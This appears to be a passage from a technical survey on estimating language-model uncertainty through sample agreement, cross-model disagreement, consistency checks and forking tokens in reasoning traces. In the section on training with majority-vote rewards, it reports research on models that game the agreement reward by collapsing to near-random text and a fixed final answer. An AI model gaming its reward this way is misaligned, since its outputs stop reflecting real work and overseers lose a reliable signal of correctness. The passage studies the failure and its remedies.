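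Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit did not test this. Many of the confident errors were reproducible. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, even though each wrote their own prompts. Faults in the benchmark may explain some of these errors, because Ding found that a minority of questions seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

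Samples can also agree on a multiple-choice answer because of its position among the options. Ding tested this by putting the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drawing 50 samples for each order. The mini model's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and gpt-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The mini model chose the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D only 15% or 16% of the time, whatever it contained.

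So if 90% of samples choose C, part of that agreement may come from the option's position. The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order, so a simple preference for some letters shouldn't have made that order easier. With 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, and some of the drop could be due to chance.

The participants may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between the mini and full models in May 2026 with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. The full model's answers again agreed with each other more (0.89 versus 0.82), and both models got 48% of the questions right. The full model's rank correlation was also lower (0.35 versus 0.41), but that difference was well within the noise. The finding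 that gpt-4.1's answers agree more without being more accurate is therefore better supported than the finding that their agreement is a worse signal.

The main audit also covers only older models without reasoning training. A small check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, which reason internally before answering, gave similar results, and some of their confident errors matched those of gpt-4.1. Ding drew ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of them, and the majority was wrong in 36% of those cases. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, the majority was wrong in only 20% of its high-agreement cases, and the rank correlation was 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus. But Sonnet's lead in overall accuracy, 63% to 58%, is only two questions, and Ding could not control the sampling temperature.

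### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* studies the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same error in every sample. The researchers counted these self-consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

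To see which methods could detect self-consistent errors, the researchers built two test sets for each model and dataset. One included only self-consistent errors, and the other only errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors. On the self-consistent errors, its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, and was below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

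The definition of self-consistent errors nearly forces AUROC below chance. If we compute semantic entropy from the same samples that define these errors, every such error has zero entropy. A correct answer that also has zero entropy ties with the error and counts as half in the AUROC, while one with any variation has higher entropy and counts as zero. If 90% of correct answers are unanimous, AUROC is 0.45. The measured values don't follow this rule exactly, since two of them are slightly above 0.5, but it explains why they cluster just below 0.5.

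The experiment therefore doesn't measure how semantic entropy performs on an ordinary mix of errors, but it shows that anyone relying on agreement will miss almost all of this group. The counts also show that the group doesn't shrink as models grow.

Other signals also lost accuracy on these errors, but not all of it. The probability that a model assigned to "true" when judging its own answer had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Probes trained on the models' activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. So a model's activations can contain information about an error that is missing from its repeated answers.

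The causes are not yet settled. *Too Consistent to Detect* suggests common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later supervised training. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, offer some indirect support for the role of misconceptions. They found that probes far outperformed semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular false belief, but only about matched it on standard questions. The probes read activations from answers supplied by the researchers, so we don't know whether they would do as well on answers the models wrote themselves.

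### Do wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning?

Vote share mixes together how often a model is right and how its errors are distributed. Althoubi separates the two with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's samples are the same. For a question with n wrong answers, of which n_a are the particular answer a,

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

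This index is pairwise agreement calculated over only the wrong answers. If the wrong answers are A, A, A, B and C, three of the ten pairs match, so the index is 0.3. It is 0 if all the wrong answers are different and 1 if they are all the same.

Now suppose a model gave these five wrong answers along with three right ones. The right answer ties with A at three votes each. At the same accuracy, the right answer would have won by three votes to one if the wrong answers had all been different, and lost by five to three if they had all been A.

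Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their training data and methods also differ. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off without changing the model's weights. The experiment used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. The table gives the average collision index over questions with at least two wrong answers.

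| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning increased the index in all ten comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin flip, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models and both answered the same questions. The individual results are also imprecise, with four of the ten confidence intervals including zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten changes were in the same direction.

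The high values on GPQA and MMLU-Pro partly reflect their format. A four-option question has only three wrong options, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. But the options and their order were the same with reasoning on and off, so a fixed preference for certain positions can't explain why wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on.

A more serious objection was that the averages covered different questions, because the models made far fewer errors with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8B model got at least two samples wrong on 25 questions with reasoning and on 117 without it. Those 25 may have been the questions with the most tempting wrong answers.

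Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions where the model made at least two errors in both modes, dropping AMC at 32B because it had only seven such questions. Reasoning still increased the index in all nine remaining comparisons, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before. The remaining comparisons on the mathematics benchmarks were also small, with 12 to 28 questions each.

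These results suggest that voting should work worse for reasoning models, but the models' higher accuracy largely makes up for this. When most of the samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed. The distribution can matter only when fewer than half of the samples are right, and reasoning reduced the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The factor was smallest on GPQA, at about 1.4, and largest on AMC, at 6.5 for the 32B model. Some of the remaining questions had no correct samples, so voting could not help with them.

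Across the study's eight models, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When a minority of the samples were right, voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. We would expect a lower rate for reasoning models if their errors coincide more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

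Agreement was a slightly weaker confidence signal with reasoning on. For the 8B model, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it. On the other four benchmarks pooled, it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. The 32B model showed the same pattern. This fits Del and colleagues' suggestion that a long trace settles some of the model's uncertainty before the vote. But the pattern was less consistent within individual benchmarks, and it did not hold between models.

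Bahuguna found that agreement did not show which questions were safe to vote on. Althoubi also presents the concentration of errors as the missing explanation for this result, but it can't be the full explanation because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning training.

### Training that reduces variety

The Qwen3 experiment holds training fixed and changes only whether the model writes a long trace. Training can also change how varied the traces are. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually checks only the final answer, so a model can drop all but one of the methods that lead to the correct answer without losing any reward.

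Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, tested whether this training narrows a model's reasoning or only its choice of words. They took models trained on another model's traces and compared them before and after reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 128 continuations from each of 200 points in partly finished solutions to AIME problems. A language model then grouped the continuations by meaning.

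Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct continuations by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Gemma-3-12B. The share of the most common continuation rose by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. Since rewordings of the same step counted as one continuation, the models lost variety in their next steps as well as in their wording.

Saha and colleagues then trained models to solve mazes, where it is easy to tell a valid move from an invalid one. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. When the researchers blocked all moves into walls, the original model solved 62.6% and the trained one only 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid invalid moves but also made it try fewer of the valid routes.

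The trained models showed less variety but were better at recovering from mistakes. At dead ends in the mazes, Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, the trained models were also better at reaching the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into their reasoning. Some of the lost variety was therefore useless or harmful.

Samples from a model with fewer ways to reason may agree more often for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, which would make their agreement a less reliable guide to uncertainty. Saha and colleagues don't show this directly, because they studied next steps rather than final answers and took their starting points from solutions that reached the right answer.

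### When agreement is the reward

Some training methods reward agreement itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced one for questions without an answer key. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded samples more likely. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, but its accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

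In the question from the start of this section, a wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the true answer 0.35. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training with this reward makes it more likely, and it wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is true. On our question, agreement would rise from 45% towards 100% while accuracy fell from 35% towards zero.

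By the end of one training run that *TRUER* (2026) audited, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward mistakes. The other 18% were right answers that went unrewarded.

It is surprising, then, that the method improves accuracy at all, let alone beyond the starting model's own majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it makes little sense to consider one question at a time, because each training step adds together the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies them to the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label does lasting damage only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

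They tested this by corrupting true labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged, with a cosine of about 1 between the corrupted and correct directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut the cosine to 0.29. Errors from majority votes behaved like the random flips. The model's majority answer had been wrong on 66 difficult held-out problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as new samples alone would produce.

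Learning from other questions can therefore correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues expect this to fail when a misconception affects many questions at once, or when training repeats the same questions so often that errors build up. We also expect samples to agree on wrong answers in those cases.

Even in the successful run, agreement became a worse guide to accuracy as the model trained on votes. On MATH-500, this training raised single-sample accuracy by 24 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by less than 3, from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training on true answers raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. On the training questions, the average vote share started 9 points above accuracy. That gap grew to 15 points with training on votes but stayed at 9 to 10 with training on true answers.

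Longer training can break the link between agreement and correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zuo and colleagues had used. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on true answers. But when it was trained on a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward because the samples always agree.

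This can also happen when the text makes sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had to work out how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water. Its trace reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. Every sample for the question ended in 0, so each one received the full reward. By vote share or answer entropy, the model was completely certain.

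Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems helped, even when they identified the easy problems by vote share alone. Accuracy didn't collapse with test sets as small as 30 questions, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse. Taking all the labels from the model's votes before training also kept the process stable, with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, produced much less of the improvement that true labels would have given.

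The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues could find that point using correct answers to just 1% of the training problems. They needed these answers because agreement kept rising as accuracy fell.

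## Conflicts between models, wordings and linked questions

Drawing another sample changes only the random choices made during decoding, so an error caused by the model or the wording of the question can recur in every sample. To expose such an error, we have to reword the question, use a second model, or ask another question whose answer is logically tied to the original answer. The resulting conflicts are not all evidence of the same thing.

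### Rewording the question

Two wordings of a question that mean the same thing have the same answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether models answer such wordings consistently, using forecasting questions whose answers nobody can look up yet. One question asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports would fall below 50% by 2035, and a paraphrase asked whether its contribution to worldwide exports would drop under 50% before 2035. The test covered 104 questions, each in several wordings. The highest and lowest forecasts for the same question differed by more than 0.2 on 30.8% of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% for GPT-4.

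They also asked the models exactly the same question four times. Random variation explained less than 20% of the large differences, so resampling a single wording would have missed most of them. Ding's test with reordered answer options works on the same principle.

If two forecasts for equivalent questions are very different, at least one must be off, but the difference doesn't show which. This reasoning holds only if the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, but the two banana questions could still differ by a year, depending on how one reads "by 2035".

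When a question has several right answers, two answers can conflict without either being wrong. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences such as 7, 11, 15. The next number is 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but 15 under another rule on the list the models had to choose from. The team asked for the next number in one conversation and the rule in another. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003 and 82% for GPT-4. If the number and the rule were both valid, a mismatch shows only that the model read the sequence differently each time. When asked whether their answers matched, the two older models overestimated their consistency and GPT-4 underestimated it.

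### Reading one model's trace with another

Two models that give different answers can't both be right if the question has only one right answer, but they can in open-ended work, so a conflict there is only a reason to look closer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a code migration in which a second model, tried because it was cheaper, disagreed with the first on one unit of code. The disagreement led to the discovery of the first accepted translation that was silently wrong.

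Comparing two models' final answers shows only whether they agree on each question. A finer method compares their next-token probabilities throughout one reasoning trace. The first model writes the trace, and then both models assign probabilities to the next token at each position, given the question and the trace so far. Both models get the same text, so their probabilities can't differ merely because the models took different reasoning paths.

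Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, measured the difference at position t with cross-entropy:

D_t = −Σ_y p_t(y) ln q_t(y)

where p_t(y) is the probability that the writing model gives to token y, and q_t(y) is the second model's. The writer was a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the second model was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family. For each trace, they averaged the 100 highest values and used the result to predict whether the answer was wrong. AUROC was 0.773 on MATH500, compared with 0.718 for the same calculation using only the writer's entropy. On GSM8K it was 0.851 against 0.817.

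Cross-entropy equals the generating model's own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures disagreement between the models and is zero when they agree. If both models split their probability evenly between two tokens, the cross-entropy is 0.69 nats even though they agree completely. If the second model moves to 90% and 10%, the cross-entropy rises to 1.20 nats. The score therefore already includes the entropy it was compared with, and the modest gains in AUROC are roughly what the second model added.

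The second model was also far stronger, with 97.4% of MATH500 questions right against 27.6% for the writer, so anyone able to run it would do better to use its answers. The study is more informative about where the two models differ. The highest disagreement values fell mostly in the first fifth of a trace, and words that plan the next step were about seven times as common among the top 1% of tokens as overall. When the stronger model chose about 4% of the tokens, at points of high disagreement, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. When it chose a random 25% of the tokens, accuracy was 26.4%.

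The second model can also be the weaker one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, usually compared the writer with a smaller model from the same family. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy. This is zero when the models agree, however unsure both are, and with base-2 logarithms it can't exceed 1. For a choice between two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 90% for the first token give a divergence of only 0.15, while 95% and 10% give 0.62.

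A token counts as divergent when this value passes a threshold. The threshold was 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3. Confidence in the answer starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each divergent token until it reaches its minimum of 0.05 at the tenth. Across eight models and four mathematics benchmarks, the average calibration error was 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores based on the probabilities of the whole trace.

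Ranking improved much less. Average AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for the whole-trace scores, so the count mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores. Combining the count with the average token probability raised AUROC to 0.808 with almost the same calibration error. A raw count also tends to grow with trace length, so part of the signal may be that hard problems produce longer traces.

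Li and colleagues also tried the method on models whose token probabilities they treated as hidden. Two small Qwen2.5 models read traces written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and the confidence depended on how many tokens the two differed on. Average calibration error was 13.7% to 16.3%, depending on the prompt, compared with 32.1% to 40.2% for DeepSeek's stated confidence. But the count was often worse than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.671, against 0.855 for stated confidence. This isn't surprising, since neither small model wrote the answer. Using the count only to scale down the stated confidence worked better. It kept AUROC at 0.858 and cut the calibration error from 40.8% to 6.3%.

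For short calculations, it may be worth the extra compute to have a second model solve the problem rather than only score the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the first model's answer was under a second model. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. On the math benchmark GSM8K, its AUROC was only 0.623. Having the second model solve the problem and checking whether the answers matched gave 0.898, though the second model was the more accurate one in these pairs.

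The signal can also fail altogether. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to the second model sharing the first's weaknesses.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more on their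 errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both find the true answer count as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with accurate models.

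Newer results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Ding's small check across providers also found some shared confident errors.

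Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. For k models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). If the correlation stays the same, adding more models cannot raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

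Agreement was still a sign of accuracy, since the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all items and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together, but all nine models were wrong on 29 of those 319 items. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion.

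Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group gets the same problem wrong. When that happens, no vote or choice among their answers can be right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a grading error could look like a shared mistake.

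Choosing models that differ more can reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there, so they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. This is useful for detecting uncertainty, because disagreement replaced some of the shared errors. On TruthfulQA, however, the diverse groups gave only 0.18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

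Choosing models from different companies is a cruder approach, and it may not help much. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. They both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and replacing one model with another that errs 10% of the time reduces it to 6.3%.

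Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families had a similarly small effect. They tested 15 open models, using probes to classify claims as true or false from each model's activations. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. A more accurate second model is usually a better check than one chosen only because it is from a different family.

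### Questions that cannot both have the same answer

Agreement between models can't prove an answer right, and a conflict between them doesn't show which model is wrong. Conflicting answers to linked questions can prove that a single model has made a mistake, without an answer key or another model's answer, though they don't show which answer is wrong.

If a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", at least one answer is wrong, whatever X and Y are. The same is true if it answers no to both, unless X and Y are equal. The questions have to be asked separately, because a model that sees both can easily make its answers match.

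In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues reported that models sometimes give contradictory answers to pairs of linked questions and justify each answer with its own plausible trace. Someone reading either trace alone might see nothing wrong, but at least one of them supports a false conclusion.

The method comes from software testing, where programmers run a program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. Fluri and colleagues applied it to AI systems whose answers people can't check directly. A consistency check specifies how the inputs are related and how the correct outputs must then be related. If the model's outputs violate the required relation, at least one of them is wrong.

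Researchers have found inconsistent ratings even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5.

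Language models failed much more often at forecasting. The table gives the share of question sets on which each model's violation score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a running total never fall from one year to a later one, and forecasts of a record time never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
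| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, while the negation score is the gap itself. For Bayes' rule, a gap of 0.04 is enough to reach a score of 0.2.

The proof is less obvious for probabilities than for a double yes, because a forecast of 0.7 isn't simply true or false. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the squared errors of the original forecasts add up to 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and those of the corrected forecasts to 0.32. If it doesn't happen, the totals are 0.74 and 0.72. The corrected pair has the smaller total error either way, so we know before the event is decided that the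 original pair was flawed. We still don't know whether the 0.7, the 0.5 or both were too high.

A gambler could exploit the same flaw. If the model were willing to buy $1 bets at its own prices, the gambler could sell it one on each outcome, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a common scale for ten kinds of check. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market with a particular pricing rule. For a forecast a of an event and b of its negation, it is

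V = −2 ln{√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b]}

This score is zero when a + b = 1. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is about 0.043, well above the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues counted as a failure. The same error scores higher when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both sums are off by 0.1. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

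These scores can help compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. Scores on a conditional-probability check correlated at 0.92 with the forecasters' Brier scores on prediction-market questions, and at 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be slightly less accurate.

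### Consistent and wrong

A logical conflict between answers means that at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can be wrong too. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Similarly, a model that judges 61 to be larger than 72 can answer yes when asked whether 61 is larger and no when asked whether 72 is larger, so its answers are consistent but both wrong.

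Gorbett and colleagues worked out how many of two models' shared errors a consistency check can prove. They paired each false claim with a true opposite and asked both models about each claim separately. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so each has contradicted itself, and we know without an answer key that they share an error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so they don't share a contradiction. If both reject it, their answers look the same as if they had agreed on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone can't guarantee more than those 6 shared errors, because the models could have given the same verdicts if the false claims in the other 4 pairs were true.

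They then measured this on three datasets covering reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. The models answered yes or no without writing a reasoning trace, and the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes. When two models accepted the same claim, it was false in 8% to 37% of cases, depending on the dataset (medians over pairs of models). Contradictions alone could prove errors in only 2% to 11% of cases.

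The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors were harder to prove. Of the claims that two probes both accepted, 5% to 22% were false, but contradictions could prove only 0.5% to 5% false. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts, so in many of the remaining errors the probes accepted false claims and rejected true ones.

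Making a model more consistent can hide an error without correcting it. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its failure rate on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against their inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

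## The points at which reasoning paths part

When resampling, rewording or a linked question produces conflicting final answers, we know that the reasoning diverged but not where. To find the point of divergence, we have to determine which answers the model could still have reached from each point in a trace.

### Resampling from every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. Their method works as follows:

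1. Generate one reasoning path by greedy decoding. This is the base path.
2. At each position in the base path, list the tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each token on the list, keep the base path up to that position, add the token and let the model finish the text 30 times.
4. Record the final answers.

If o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after token w at position t, the answer distribution at that position is

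o_t = Σ_w p(w) o_{t,w}

where p(w) is the model's probability for w. Suppose someone asks who the British head of state is, and the model starts its reasoning with the current year. It has a 60% chance of writing "2024" and a 40% chance of writing "2021". If "2024" leads to King Charles in 90% of continuations and "2021" does so in 10%, the answer distribution gives King Charles 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Once the model has written "2024", his share jumps to 90%. The year is a forking point, a place where the choice of the next token sharply changes the likely final answer.

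Plotting the answer distribution along the base path gives one curve for each possible answer. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt shifts in these curves, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one shift in 27% to 43% of questions on each of four mathematics and question-answering tasks. The share was 63% when the language model had to join the last letters of four names, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips.

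In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with the answer Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The model's confidence in its leading answer rose from about 40% at the first token to almost 100% at the last, so the final probability alone would not have revealed the earlier uncertainty.

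Some forks came at words that a reader would expect to matter. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose value was 8.9, the right answer. When it then had to write the number, it gave "9" a 54% chance and "8" a 29% chance, and the base path continued with 9.8. Other forks came at tokens that seemed unimportant. In a word problem about electricity use, two forks occurred at opening brackets that introduced optional details such as a unit. At the second, the most likely answer became either $3,528 or $504, depending on the next token. Both were wrong, although the right answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

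The plotted curves show only what happened along the base path. A model can also pass a fork without any visible shift, if the base path takes the likely branch and a less likely token would have led elsewhere. To measure this, Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens at each position that would have changed the answer distribution by a large amount. Their threshold was a distance of 0.6, which for two possible answers means moving at least 42 percentage points of probability from one to the other. If this total is h_t at position t, the chance of getting through the whole path without taking such a token is

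S = Π_t (1 − h_t)

(The paper prints the formula differently, but only this form gives the falling curves it plots.) The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Even if each of 100 tokens has only a 2% chance of sending the model elsewhere, the path survives just 13% of the time. This is why the coin puzzle could have a survival rate of only 20% without any abrupt shifts.

### Separating forks from sampling noise

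The method used about a million tokens for each base path, but 30 continuations per position still give a noisy estimate. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error of its estimate is 9 percentage points. Estimates at two neighbouring positions would typically differ by about 13 points even if the token between them made no difference. A shift that persists is better evidence of a fork than a single jump, because each later position is estimated from new continuations.

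Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the movement is noise. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions, resampling an ordinary Llama model at every token and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at every sentence. They took 200 continuations per branch. On two questions they took up to 1,000, and the curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at only a few points. The noise fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if each continuation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. So most of the jitter in a low-sample curve comes from the sampling, and most tokens have little effect on the answer.

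This reduces the number of samples needed. The 2026 method first splits the trace into segments at abrupt changes. Within each segment, it pools answers from neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. When the Llama model resampled at every token, 30 smoothed continuations were about as accurate as 220 unsmoothed ones. When it resampled at every fourth token, they were about as accurate as 100 unsmoothed ones.

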